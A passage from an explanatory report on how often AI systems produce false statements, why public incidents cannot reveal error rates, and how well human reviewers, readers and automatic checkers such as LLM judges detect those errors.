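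Bad data explains only the earthquake story. In most of the other cases, a model apparently produced something that no source contained. MyCity is harder to classify, because an outsider can't tell whether its software found the wrong page or its model misstated the right one.

Olive, the Woolworths assistant with the old script about its mother, also gave customers wrong prices. Woolworths has since removed the script, but that would not correct the prices. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the prices may have been wrong because the model had no reliable connection to current data.

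A lack of review contributed to most of the incidents. Apple's summaries and the two chatbots' answers went straight to readers, so nobody could stop them. Many people handled Deloitte's report and the police report and could have looked up a reference or a fixture, but they evidently assumed that the facts were right or that someone else had checked.

Errors were discovered fastest when ordinary people could check the output against their own experience. Anyone in Santa Barbara knew that there had been no earthquake. Few readers of a welfare report would know whether the academic books it cites exist, and a shop owner asks a chatbot about the law because they don't know the answer. Organisations did not always act promptly once an error was discovered. Apple took a month to suspend its summaries and New York left its chatbot running, while Cursor, whose customers were threatening to leave,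 acted faster.

### What incident reports cannot show

Outsiders questioned the output in all six cases. These cases can't show how often internal checks work, because when an editor deletes a false sentence before publication, there is usually no incident to report.

The known cases also leave out errors that nobody noticed. According to CBS News, false alarms from the USGS service were fairly common, but they rarely involved an earthquake as large, or an area as populated, as the one Quakebot reported. If Quakebot had reported a small tremor in the desert, few people would have questioned it. MyCity's errors became known because journalists tested the chatbot, and their tests do not show how many business owners received similar advice or followed it.

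Nor can anyone calculate an error rate from news reports. The number of errors that become public depends on three things:

reported errors = answers given × error rate × share of errors that anyone reports

News stories about chatbot errors don't show how common the errors are, because the share that gets reported is unknown. Suppose a chatbot has given a million answers and the press has reported ten false ones. If the press reports one error in 100, the chatbot made 1,000 errors, a rate of 0.1%. If the press reports only one in 10,000, the chatbot made 100,000 errors, a rate of 10%.

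Databases of incidents have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms that people submit, so it doesn't record the times a system worked. Its roundup for February to April 2026 has ten entries in a category that includes fake citations, fabricated quotations and faulty legal filings (AI Incident Database, 2026). Given how often models cite sources that don't support their claims, ten must be a tiny fraction of the cases worldwide. The database added 148 incidents from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), but its editors add incidents after they happen, so that figure doesn't show how many occurred in those months.

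The OECD's larger monitor had collected about 18,500 incidents and hazards from news articles by October 2026. Its total is not a count of false statements. For example, one entry that month was about the possibility that YouTube's AI summaries would reduce video makers' revenue, whether or not the summaries were accurate. The OECD also notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news even though they seem to be getting more attention, so the apparent trend depends on what they are measured against.

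These cases can't show whether people would have made fewer errors. Journalists' basketball reports also contained errors, and the police misreported the number of Dutch officers, with no evidence that they used Copilot to get it. A fair comparison would need the error rates of people and software doing the same work, including in reports that never made the news.

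## How well do people find the errors?

Experiments, unlike public incidents, can show how well checking works, provided the researchers know which statements are wrong. In basketball reports, one trained checker found more than four-fifths of the known errors, and two checkers together found nearly all of them. But people given a chatbot's answers and nothing to check them against did little better than chance at telling which were right.

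### Trained checkers with the data in front of them

The error counts for basketball reports come from a method that Thomson and Reiter published in 2020. It begins with a qualification test, in which candidates from an online job platform mark the errors in a report the researchers have already checked. Candidates pass if they find at least 70% of the known errors. Of the 18 people who took the first test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. Three of those four did the main work, and all three regularly played or watched basketball.

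Three people then check each report separately. They receive it as a Word document, with links to the game's statistics and about four pages of instructions. They mark the wrong words and list each error below the text, with its category and, if possible, a correction. A curator compares the three versions and keeps the errors that at least two people found. If they marked the same problem in different ways, the curator keeps the simplest marking. Thomson and Reiter also tried five people per report, but this cost more and made little difference to the results.

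Each person needs about 25 minutes to check a 300-word report. Paying three people costs about US$30, including the platform's fees, and a researcher needs another 30 minutes to combine their work.

For the later set of 90 reports, Thomson and colleagues added a verification step. Four people rechecked every marking on which the three annotators hadn't agreed exactly, including those the curator had rejected. Three of the four were the original annotators, but the researchers didn't tell them what they had marked the first time. The curator's list had 1,836 errors, of which 796 were rechecked. All four confirmed 88% of those 796, and three of the four confirmed another 7%. The researchers removed the remaining 37.

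They scored the annotators against the verified list. Recall is the share of real errors that an annotator marks, and precision is the share of an annotator's marks that are real errors.

| Whose marks count | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One person's | 82–87% | 92–98% |
| Anything that either of two people marked | 96–98% | Not reported |
| Only what both of two people marked | 68–74% | 98.6–99.5% |
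| Only what all three people marked | 61% | 99.9% |

A publisher that wants to miss as few errors as possible should therefore check anything that either of two readers questions. Keeping only the errors both readers agree on reduces false alarms but misses more than a quarter of the errors.

The recall figures are probably too high, because the list of errors came from the same three annotators' marks. It leaves out any error that all three missed and most errors that only one of them noticed. Nearly every listed error was found by at least two of the three, so any pair of annotators was almost certain to include someone who had found it.

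A second experiment avoids this problem. When Thomson and colleagues had people check 40 journalists' reports, they first planted 355 errors of their own. They swapped players for their teammates, changed numbers, and replaced words such as "win" with their opposites. At least two of the three people who checked each report found 94% of the planted errors. If each person finds an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three find it is

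3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This equals 0.94 when *p* is about 0.85, so each person alone would have found about 85% of the planted errors. That is in the middle of the table's range for one person. Two people together would have found about 98%, since the chance that both miss an error is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%.

But these errors were simpler than many real ones, and some made the report contradict itself. One report said the Charlotte Hornets "lost to" the Indiana Pacers, and its next sentence said the Hornets won their second game in a row. The researchers had planted the errors because they expected the journalists to make very few, and feared that the checkers would become complacent if they found nothing. So the 94% comes from people who were finding about nine planted errors in every report.

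### Two right answers to one wrong sentence

Annotators can agree that a sentence is wrong but disagree about what is wrong with it. One generated report of a game between the Toronto Raptors and the Miami Heat named "Dwyane Dragic" as the only other Raptor to score at least ten points. Nobody by that name played, and the statistics given for him match neither of the two players the sentence could be about.

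| The sentence | Goran Dragić of the Heat | Lou Williams of the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 22 | 29 |
| 9 of 17 shots | 8 of 16 | 9 of 18 |
| 3 of 7 three-point shots | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 3 of 3 free throws | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| 6 rebounds | 2 | 1 |
| 5 assists | 5 | 2 |

One annotator decided the sentence was about Dragić. On that reading most of the numbers were correct, but "Raptor" was wrong because he played for the other team. The second annotator kept "Raptor", changed the name to Lou Williams and corrected seven numbers. The first marked seven errors and the second marked nine.

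Annotators are instructed to prefer the version with fewer errors, but they would have to try several players to find it. Thomson and colleagues doubt that either version is the only correct one, since the system that wrote the sentence had no record of which player it referred to. The disagreement hardly matters to an editor, because both annotators would have stopped the sentence from being published.

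### When the checkers are less reliable

The basketball annotators knew the sport, had passed a test and were mostly checking facts they could look up in a table of statistics. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) describes a less favourable task. The travel site trivago uses an LLM to write "highlights", short statements about what makes a hotel attractive, from descriptions and reviews. The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers online to compare 496 highlights with the hotels' descriptions. Two people read each highlight and marked anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description.

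Each person also received two highlights with obvious errors, as a test of attention. One described a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24% of participants passed these checks, although the researchers had run three pilot studies and offered £8 an hour plus a bonus of £4.60 an hour for passing.

The two people who read the same highlight rarely marked the same words. The researchers measured their agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when their marks match completely. The score was 0.34 for hotels with longer descriptions and 0.28 for those with shorter ones. When a match also required the same type of error, the scores fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

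Many of the marks were false alarms. Experts at the company examined 60 of them and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error, despite advice to search the page with Ctrl+F. Of the 28 real errors, the experts thought only two were likely to lead to a claim for compensation or seriously damage the company's reputation.

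Better annotators don't always solve this. Dušek reports that in a comparison of LLMs with carefully selected people on data-to-text output, only about half of the passages the people marked were real errors, far below the 92% to 98% for basketball. One likely reason is that basketball leaves less room for opinion. For 88% of the basketball errors in the second look, none of the four verifiers thought another person might disagree. Hotel highlights are supposed to be flattering, and the annotators had to accept phrases such as "a local gem" while rejecting unsupported claims.

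Readers of published research often can't tell what kind of checking produced an error rate. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. For 41 of them, the paper did not describe any step to ensure the quality of the annotations, such as a pilot study or training. Eighteen didn't provide the annotation guidelines, and 11 didn't give the number of annotators. One paper's instructions were to give a score of 0 for "no stuff that is not factual". Only eight reported all ten details that the researchers considered essential.

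Twenty of the evaluations reported high agreement between annotators and two reported low agreement. Since low agreement is common in tasks like the hotel highlights, the researchers suspect that authors who found low agreement sometimes didn't report it, perhaps because they feared that reviewers would reject the paper. They argue that low agreement doesn't always mean the work was careless, because some questions have more than one reasonable answer.

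### Reviewers with other work to do

Most organisations ask an employee, rather than a hired annotator, to look over a draft and approve it, usually as one of many duties. Medicine has some of the best evidence on this kind of review, because clinicians have long signed off notes that someone or something else drafted.

Their review can be very effective. *For the record*, an overview of research on software that writes medical notes from speech, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a fall of almost nine-tenths, similar to the best basketball annotator's result. The reviewers had advantages, though. A clinician who dictated a note knows what it should contain, and a misheard word often makes the sentence nonsensical. An LLM's mistakes are usually fluent, and the person who approves a generated sales report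 may never have seen the figures.

Simulations show that reviewers miss some clinically important errors even under controlled conditions. Omissions may be especially hard to find, but the basketball experiments provide no evidence of this because they didn't count omissions.

Review also takes time. According to *For the record*, clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In a separate comparison, the software produced a note from a 15-minute consultation in about a minute.

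Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI-drafted replies to patients' messages with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing such drafts than writing the replies themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). If so, physicians can save time with the drafts only by editing them less thoroughly than the drafts require. The study doesn't show how many physicians do this, but an organisation that introduces drafting software to save time, and relies on review to make it safe, should expect the two aims to conflict.

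### Readers who see only the answer

A chatbot's customer usually has no source data, no training and no instruction to look for errors. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people in that position can judge an answer. Across several experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with an LLM's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple choice, on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the researchers chose questions on which the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

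Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations trusted a randomly chosen correct answer more than a randomly chosen incorrect one 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, which the explanations didn't include.

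In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the typical long version had 115 words and the typical short version 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Customers may therefore trust a company's chatbot more, without good reason, if it gives long, detailed answers.

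The participants were supposed to rely on what they read, and those who answered trivia questions were told not to look anything up. Real customers can check, if they think to do so and know where to look. The models are also old, and an error rate near 50% is far higher than most customers will see. But fewer errors alone wouldn't make each one easier to recognise.

### Do warnings, doubts and links help?

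Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether people judge a chatbot's answers better when its wording shows how uncertain it is. They prompted the models to begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's own probability for its answer. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

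Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants know which answers to doubt, but in the multiple-choice experiments it didn't make their own answers more accurate. They chose the same answer as the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An accurate "I'm not sure" is therefore most useful to a customer who can get the answer elsewhere, such as from an official page or a member of staff.

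Showing uncertainty in colour has worked less well. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read AI-written search results on topics such as vaccine schedules and inflation, then rated how accurate, believable and trustworthy the results were. Some saw low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and others also saw high-confidence passages in green. Highlighting reduced trust whether it marked high or low confidence, possibly because readers took any colouring as a warning.

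These two results are compatible because Steyvers and colleagues measured whether people could pick out the wrong answers, whereas Li and Aral measured how much people trusted the text overall. The signals also differed, since a sentence such as "I am not sure" has an obvious meaning and applies to the whole answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that some ways of communicating uncertainty helped in earlier experiments and others did not.

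#### Less reliance is not better reliance

A warning that makes people trust everything less will also make them reject good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a disclaimer makes a customer ignore one in five at random. The customer avoids two wrong answers but loses 18 right ones. A useful warning has to make people reject the wrong answers in particular.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three kinds of help by this standard. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate from photographs the number of chickpeas in one jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856). Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus. One group received the plain advice,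 and the other three received it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that left out the answer.

The interventions made people less likely to follow bad advice, but mostly by making them follow less advice overall. Only the disclaimer made people better at deciding when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on what people did. Leaving out the answer made people rely more on their own judgement when they should, but they took significantly longer. People also tended to gain more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

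These tasks required reasoning, and the researchers avoided questions that people could look up. A disclaimer might help more where checking is easy, such as when a customer can click through to the bank's list of fees. It might also help less, because customers who see it under every answer may stop reading it, whereas each participant in the experiment answered only four questions.

#### Links reassure people who do not open them

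Citations let readers check an answer, but in Li and Aral's experiment, broken or invented links raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it about as much as valid links did. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found much the same in a live test. Participants received a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who opened them trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found the sources irrelevant, though people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to click.

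Both experiments measured how much readers said they trusted the answers, so neither shows how often readers acted on a false one. The results are still worrying because, as described earlier, models with web search often cite real pages that don't support their claims.

### What "a human reviews the output" can mean

The phrase could describe three basketball experts who each spend 25 minutes on a page with the statistics open beside them, a process that catches nearly all the errors. It could also describe a manager who reads a fluent summary on the way to a meeting. That is closer to the experiment in which people judged answers from the wording alone, although a manager who knows the business will recognise some figures as impossible.

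How well reviewers find errors depends mainly on whether they have the source data, know the subject and have time to compare each statement with the facts. Language skill seems to matter less. One of the basketball researchers, who doesn't know German, checked a generated German report with translation software, and a native speaker confirmed every error he marked. He knew the sport and could look up the game, but this was a single report, and he may have missed some errors.

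An organisation that says people review its reports should therefore be able to state how long they spend on each one and what they compare it with. Comparing the *Los Angeles Times* earthquake story with its source, for example, would not have caught the error, because the error was in the source.

The number of reports limits how thoroughly people can check them. Suppose a service publishes 5,000 reports a day and one person spends 25 minutes checking each. The checking would take about 2,080 hours a day, which would require 260 people working eight-hour shifts. Having three people check each report, at a combined US$30 per report, would cost $150,000 a day. A service of that size will either check only a sample of its reports or have people skim them.

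Careful review may also be insufficient when errors can cause serious harm. Thomson and Reiter suggest that published sports stories should average fewer than one error, and preferably about 0.1, while reports that support clinical decisions should average fewer than 0.001. If a system averages one error per report, a checker who finds 85% of them leaves 0.15 per report, which is above the preferred target for sports stories. Two independent checkers who each find 85% leave about 0.02, which meets that target but is still more than 20 times the clinical limit.

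A single checker could meet the clinical limit only if the system made no more than one error in about 150 reports. The checker would then read about 150 reports for every error, with no planted mistakes to keep them alert, and would probably find fewer than 85% of the errors.

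## How well do automatic checkers find the errors?

Software can check a report in seconds and for far less than the US$30 it cost to have three people check one basketball report. In 2021, the best automatic checker found 69% of the errors in a set of basketball reports but none of the context errors. LLMs now mark errors in some kinds of report about as well as paid annotators, though only about half of either group's marks were fully correct.

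Every checker compares the generated text with something, such as a human-written text, the data, a source document or the model's other answers. What it compares the text with largely determines which errors it misses.

### Comparing with a text that a person wrote

The oldest measures, such as BLEU, count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a human-written reference text. This overlap is a poor guide to accuracy. "The Suns beat the Grizzlies 102–91" and "The Grizzlies beat the Suns 102–91" contain the same words but name different winners, while a correct report in different words would score badly.

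Newer measures compare meaning instead of exact words, but they can also miss contradictions. In an example from Dušek, a generated forecast predicted mostly clear skies and strong winds, while the reference predicted mostly cloudy skies with rain showers. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, gave the generated forecast 0.916 out of a maximum of 1. The measure mostly detects similarity in subject and style, and the two forecasts are similar in both.

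*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 evaluation methods with people's ratings of whether short texts agreed with their data. None of the traditional similarity measures was suitable, while LLM-based methods generally did well. Methods that need human-written reference texts are also impractical for a company that generates thousands of new reports a day, because it has no such texts for them.

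Another approach is to extract facts from a generated text and compare them with those in a reference text. Goodrich, Liu and Rao (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Text Generation*, did this for summaries, using models that turn sentences into three-part facts such as "Marc Gasol, plays for, Memphis Grizzlies". The results agreed with human judgements of accuracy better than a word-overlap measure did.

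Researchers used a similar measure for basketball reports, comparing the extracted facts with the game statistics. For some systems, more than 87% of the extracted facts were correct, yet the reports averaged 16 or more errors each. Both figures can be right because the measure leaves out everything it can't extract. It covers only names and numbers, and it finds fewer than 40% of the errors in those, according to Thomson and Reiter (2021) in *Generation Challenges*.

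### Checking whether the data and the text imply each other

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) used a model trained to recognise entailment, applying it in both directions to distinguish omitted content from added content.

Suppose the data contain two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." Simple templates turn each fact into a sentence, and the model then estimates the probability that the text entails each one. It gives 97% for the location but only 4% for Blue Spice being a pub, so the text has omitted that fact. The model also estimates only an 11% probability that the two facts together entail the text, because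 the data don't mention children, so the text contains added content.

On short restaurant descriptions, the entailment method agreed with a hand-written checking program 93% of the time about whether a text contained an error. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the method right in 45 of them. On texts covering a wider range of subjects, it agreed with human ratings a little over 75% of the time.

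Some of its mistakes came from clumsy templates, such as one for nationality that worked with "French" but not with "United States". It also wrongly rejected ordinary paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price under £20. That could be a nuisance in business reports, where writers often turn figures into words like "strong" or "modest".

The method also has two limits for longer reports. It checks the whole text for added content at once, so it can detect unsupported content but can't show which words are unsupported. Its test for omissions assumes that the text should mention every fact, which a full basketball report never does. But if developers list the facts that a report must contain, the software can check for only those, which makes this one of the few automatic methods that can find omissions.

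Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022), in *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation*, repeated the examination of disagreements, once with the original researchers and once with two new people. For the restaurant texts, the two groups judged the entailment method right in 48 and 44 cases, close to the original 45. There was much less agreement about why errors had occurred. In the texts on wider subjects, the number of bad texts that passed for no specific reason rose from 8 to 25 and 28. The original researchers had first worked without written instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

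### Checking one claim at a time

Software can split a longer text into separate claims and check each against a source. The LLM judge in the HalluHard test of chatbots with web search worked this way. Splitting shows an editor which claim to look at, but it doesn't always make the checking more accurate.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested both approaches on four sets of summaries that people had already checked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries that a checker flags and the share of good ones that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages across the four sets. Where an LLM checked whole summaries, the table uses the better of two prompts.

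| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small model trained to detect hallucinations | 67% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 77% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 72% | 76% |

The LLMs did slightly better when they read the whole summary, which may be because claims lose some of their meaning when software takes them out of context. In one summary, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" falsely suggests that he played for the Grizzlies. Software would extract this as "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points", which is true, so the checker would miss the error.

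### Asking the model again

If there is no source to check against, software can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard was a simple version of this, in which a model answered twice and abstained if its answers differed.

Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question works well for catching random errors. If a model picks a birthday at random each time, two answers will match only once in 365 attempts. But if a strong association in its training text leads a model to give the same wrong answer 90% of the time, two answers will agree on the error 81% of the time, and five will all agree on it 59% of the time. Even a less consistent error can go undetected. When DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in its own name, it answered 2 or 3 in every trial, both wrong. If each came up half the time, two trials would agree on a wrong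 number half the time.

Comparing a model's repeated answers is a weak check on reports from data, because a model that mistakenly adds the total row to the rows for men and women will probably do so again.

### Looking facts up in the data

In 2021, Thomson and Reiter ran a contest that showed how difficult it is to find errors by comparing a report's names and numbers with the database, though this seems the most obvious method. Teams received 60 basketball reports in which people had marked the errors, using the method described in the previous section. Their checkers then had to find the 622 errors in 30 new reports. Four teams entered, and one submitted results both with and without a person's help.

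| Entry | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Laval University, software and one person | 84% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 52% | 49% |
| Laval University, software only | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | 8% | 31% |

Eurecom's entry was the closest to a direct lookup. Its software picked out a claim such as "18 points", worked out which player it was about, and queried the game data. Although it was designed mainly to check numbers, it found only about a fifth of the wrong ones. Looking up a figure is easy, but working out which figure to look up is much harder when a sentence is full of names, pronouns and statistics.

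The best fully automatic entry, from the Charles and Pompeu Fabra team, first used a rule-based system to write true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the report, the software selected the true sentences closest in meaning, and a language model compared them with the report's sentence and marked the wrong words. The entry found 75% of name errors and 78% of number errors, but only 51% of word errors. It checked each sentence separately, so it found no context errors, and neither did any other automatic entry.

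When the Japanese entry flagged a name as an error, it was correct 97% of the time, but it found only 36% of the name errors. A publisher could act on its flags with almost no checking, but could not assume that the unflagged names were right.

In Laval's combined entry, the software highlighted possible errors and one person made the decisions. This was much quicker than the usual method and found three-quarters of the context errors. Its overall recall of 84% was within the range for a single trained person working without software, so the main benefit was probably speed.

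#### The errors that no software found

The automatic entries all missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Thomson and Reiter sorted the rest by what a checker would have to work out:

| What the sentence does | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Compares two teams | 26 |
| Calls someone the "only other" player to do something | 14 |
| Uses data from outside the game | 11 |
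| Describes a group of players | 6 |

One report described the Nets as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Both numbers are right, but the score was a tie, so "out-scoring" is wrong. Checking the phrase "the only other Net to reach double figures" takes even more work. A checker has to confirm that the player was a Net with at least ten points, find every other Net with at least ten, and make sure the report has already mentioned them all.

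Errors like these made up 14% of the total, including the simple ones. Thomson and Reiter expected that share to grow as systems learned to avoid simple mistakes. If so, the same checker could find a smaller share of the errors in a good system's reports than in a bad system's.

### LLMs that mark errors

An LLM judge needs no special training for each subject. Developers give it the data, the text and instructions, and it lists the errors it finds. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Six LLMs and a group of paid online workers, who had passed a qualification task, marked the words that were wrong and labelled each error.

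In most cases, three of the models (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) agreed with the workers at least as well as two people agreed with each other. That was a low standard, because the people often disagreed.

The researchers therefore examined some of the marks without knowing who or what had made them. Of 216 marks by LLMs, half on these reports and half from a separate task of finding propaganda in news articles, 49.5% were fully correct. The figure was 56% for models that reason before answering. Of 108 marks by people on the reports, 45% were correct. Another 17 of the people's marks had the wrong label, which would matter less to an editor if the passage was wrong. The sample of LLM marks included equal numbers from each category, so the share of correct marks across all the LLMs' marks could be different.

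Some of the models' mistakes were trivial, such as flagging a rounded number as misleading. Others were more serious, such as one model's false statement that the data had no wind speeds. Occasionally a model marked a passage as wrong and then wrote that the passage agreed with the data.

People and models also tended to mark different things. The models' correct marks overlapped with the people's by only 24%, or 51% if the labels didn't have to match. Using both people and models might therefore find more errors than using either alone, but it would also produce more false alarms.

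The difference in cost was enormous. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with people and $3.60 with o3-mini.

When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from the prompt, the score for Llama 3.3's agreement with the researchers' own marks fell from 0.20 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect. Llama marked only a third as many errors when asked to reason step by step, because it often left an error unmarked if its reasoning produced any argument in the text's favour.

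More recent tools combine several models, as *OpeNLGauge* (2025) does with open models that mark errors and explain each one. According to Dušek, it marks more than five times as many errors as the only comparable earlier tool, and 83% of the errors it marks are correct, compared with 32% for the earlier tool. He also warns that results vary with the task. LLM judges performed very inconsistently on trivago's hotel highlights.

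Marking errors doesn't reveal omissions, so Kasner and colleagues advise combining it with some other method.

### LLMs that give a verdict or a score

Many evaluations only ask a judge whether a text is accurate, or how accurate it is. Onderková and colleagues compared such judgments with human ones on statements from FreshTab, their test based on new Wikipedia tables. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. TAPAS and TAPEX, models trained to decide whether a table supports a statement, had correlations with the human judgments of only 0.12 and 0.11. An LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.53.

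TAPEX's correlation of 0.11 is almost useless, and relying on it here would have led to the wrong conclusion: it gave most models lower scores on the new tables than on the old ones, while people found fewer errors in statements about the new ones. The LLM's correlation of 0.53 is much better, but its scores still account for only about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in the human scores.

#### Hard cases

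*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests checkers on hard cases, leaving out errors that almost any checker would catch. It uses summaries of short articles, chosen because popular checkers disagreed about them. Eleven annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, marked the errors in 660 of these summaries. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, not much better than guessing. Even the annotators' agreement was sometimes no better than chance in the first round, before they discussed their disagreements.

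Tamber and colleagues later tested newer judges on a version of this collection that left out the borderline cases. The best judge, o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 69%. They then tried a method called FaithJudge, which also shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84%. The method also raised balanced accuracy from 75% to 85% on descriptions of businesses that LLMs had written from structured data.

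That is a large improvement, but it depends on people having already checked other texts about the same source. FaithJudge is therefore useful for comparing models on a fixed set of articles. A company that writes a report from new data every morning would have no marked examples for that day's data.

The choice of judge can also change a model's apparent error rate. Tamber and colleagues had three judges use FaithJudge on the same 511 responses from o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash found hallucinations in 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself in 64 (13%), and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18%). The newer judges in Kochelka and colleagues' 2026 study disagreed even more. Rankings are more stable. All three of Tamber and colleagues' judges put Llama 4 Maverick last of the three models, though they disagreed about which came first.

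Adding more judges does not reliably help. On the hard summaries, a majority vote among several models did slightly worse than o3-mini alone, though in some other tests it did slightly better.

Better models will probably be better at finding errors, as larger and newer ones generally have been so far. But Thomson and colleagues recommend testing any cheaper method against careful human annotation, and researchers often skip this step. Dušek reports that 44% of the LLM-based evaluations in a survey of hallucination research had no human check.

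#### Scores that don't depend on the listed errors

Some automatic judges list the errors in a text and then give it an overall score. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) tested whether the errors explain the score, as a reader would assume. Three open models listed the errors in summaries and stories and rated how serious each was. The researchers then changed a list, left everything else the same, and had the model give a new score.

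Removing errors often left the score unchanged. In one representative test, removing all but one of the listed errors changed only 32% to 37% of the scores. Dušek's slides give a lower figure of 18%, without specifying how many errors were removed. In a few cases, removing errors lowered the score.

The researchers also added an error of the highest severity that covered the entire text, with the explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". More than 56% of the scores for stories and at least 29% of those for summaries did not change.

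The scores still had some value because they correlated moderately with human ratings. But a manager who sees a score of 4 out of 5 next to a list of two small errors can't assume that those errors account for the missing point. Relying on the listed errors would be safer. Software can also calculate the score by adding up a penalty for each error, so that the list always explains the score. Terentowicz and colleagues note that one existing tool does this, but its scores agree less well with human ratings.

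### When most of the text is right

Researchers usually test checkers on texts with many errors. The reports in the 2021 contest averaged about 21 each. A good system makes far fewer, so if a checker wrongly flags correct statements at the same rate, a larger share of its flags will be false alarms.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 statements, of which 20 are false, and a checker flags 80% of the false statements and 5% of the true ones. It will flag 16 false statements and 49 true ones, so only about a quarter of its 65 flags will be right. The other 935 statements will pass, including four that are false.

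In general, if *b* is the share of statements that are false, *r* is the checker's recall and *f* is the share of true statements that it wrongly flags,

share of flags that are right = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The next table uses the same checker on systems of different quality.

| False statements per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | False statements missed |
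|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | 40 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% | 0.4 |

The checker is equally good in every row. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 80% precision in the first row, but a customer whose system makes fewer errors would find that most of the checker's flags were wrong.

FaithJudge flagged 81% of the hard summaries with clear hallucinations and 13% of those with none. At those rates, if 20 out of 1,000 summaries contained hallucinations, it would flag about 16 of them along with about 130 good ones. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose the hard ones for their difficulty.

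Even a checker whose flags are mostly wrong can be useful if a person reviews them. In the example with 20 false statements, an editor would check 65 statements instead of 1,000, and correcting the 16 errors among them would reduce the error rate from 2% to 0.4%. But if software deleted every flagged statement, it would remove three true statements for each false one.

If the checker wrongly flagged only 2.5% of true statements, rather than 5%, about 40% of its flags would be right, but it would still miss four of the 20 errors. Raising its recall from 80% to 90% while the false alarm rate stayed at 5% would reduce the missed errors to two, but nearly three-quarters of its flags would still be wrong.

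## Which system designs prevent false statements, and at what cost?

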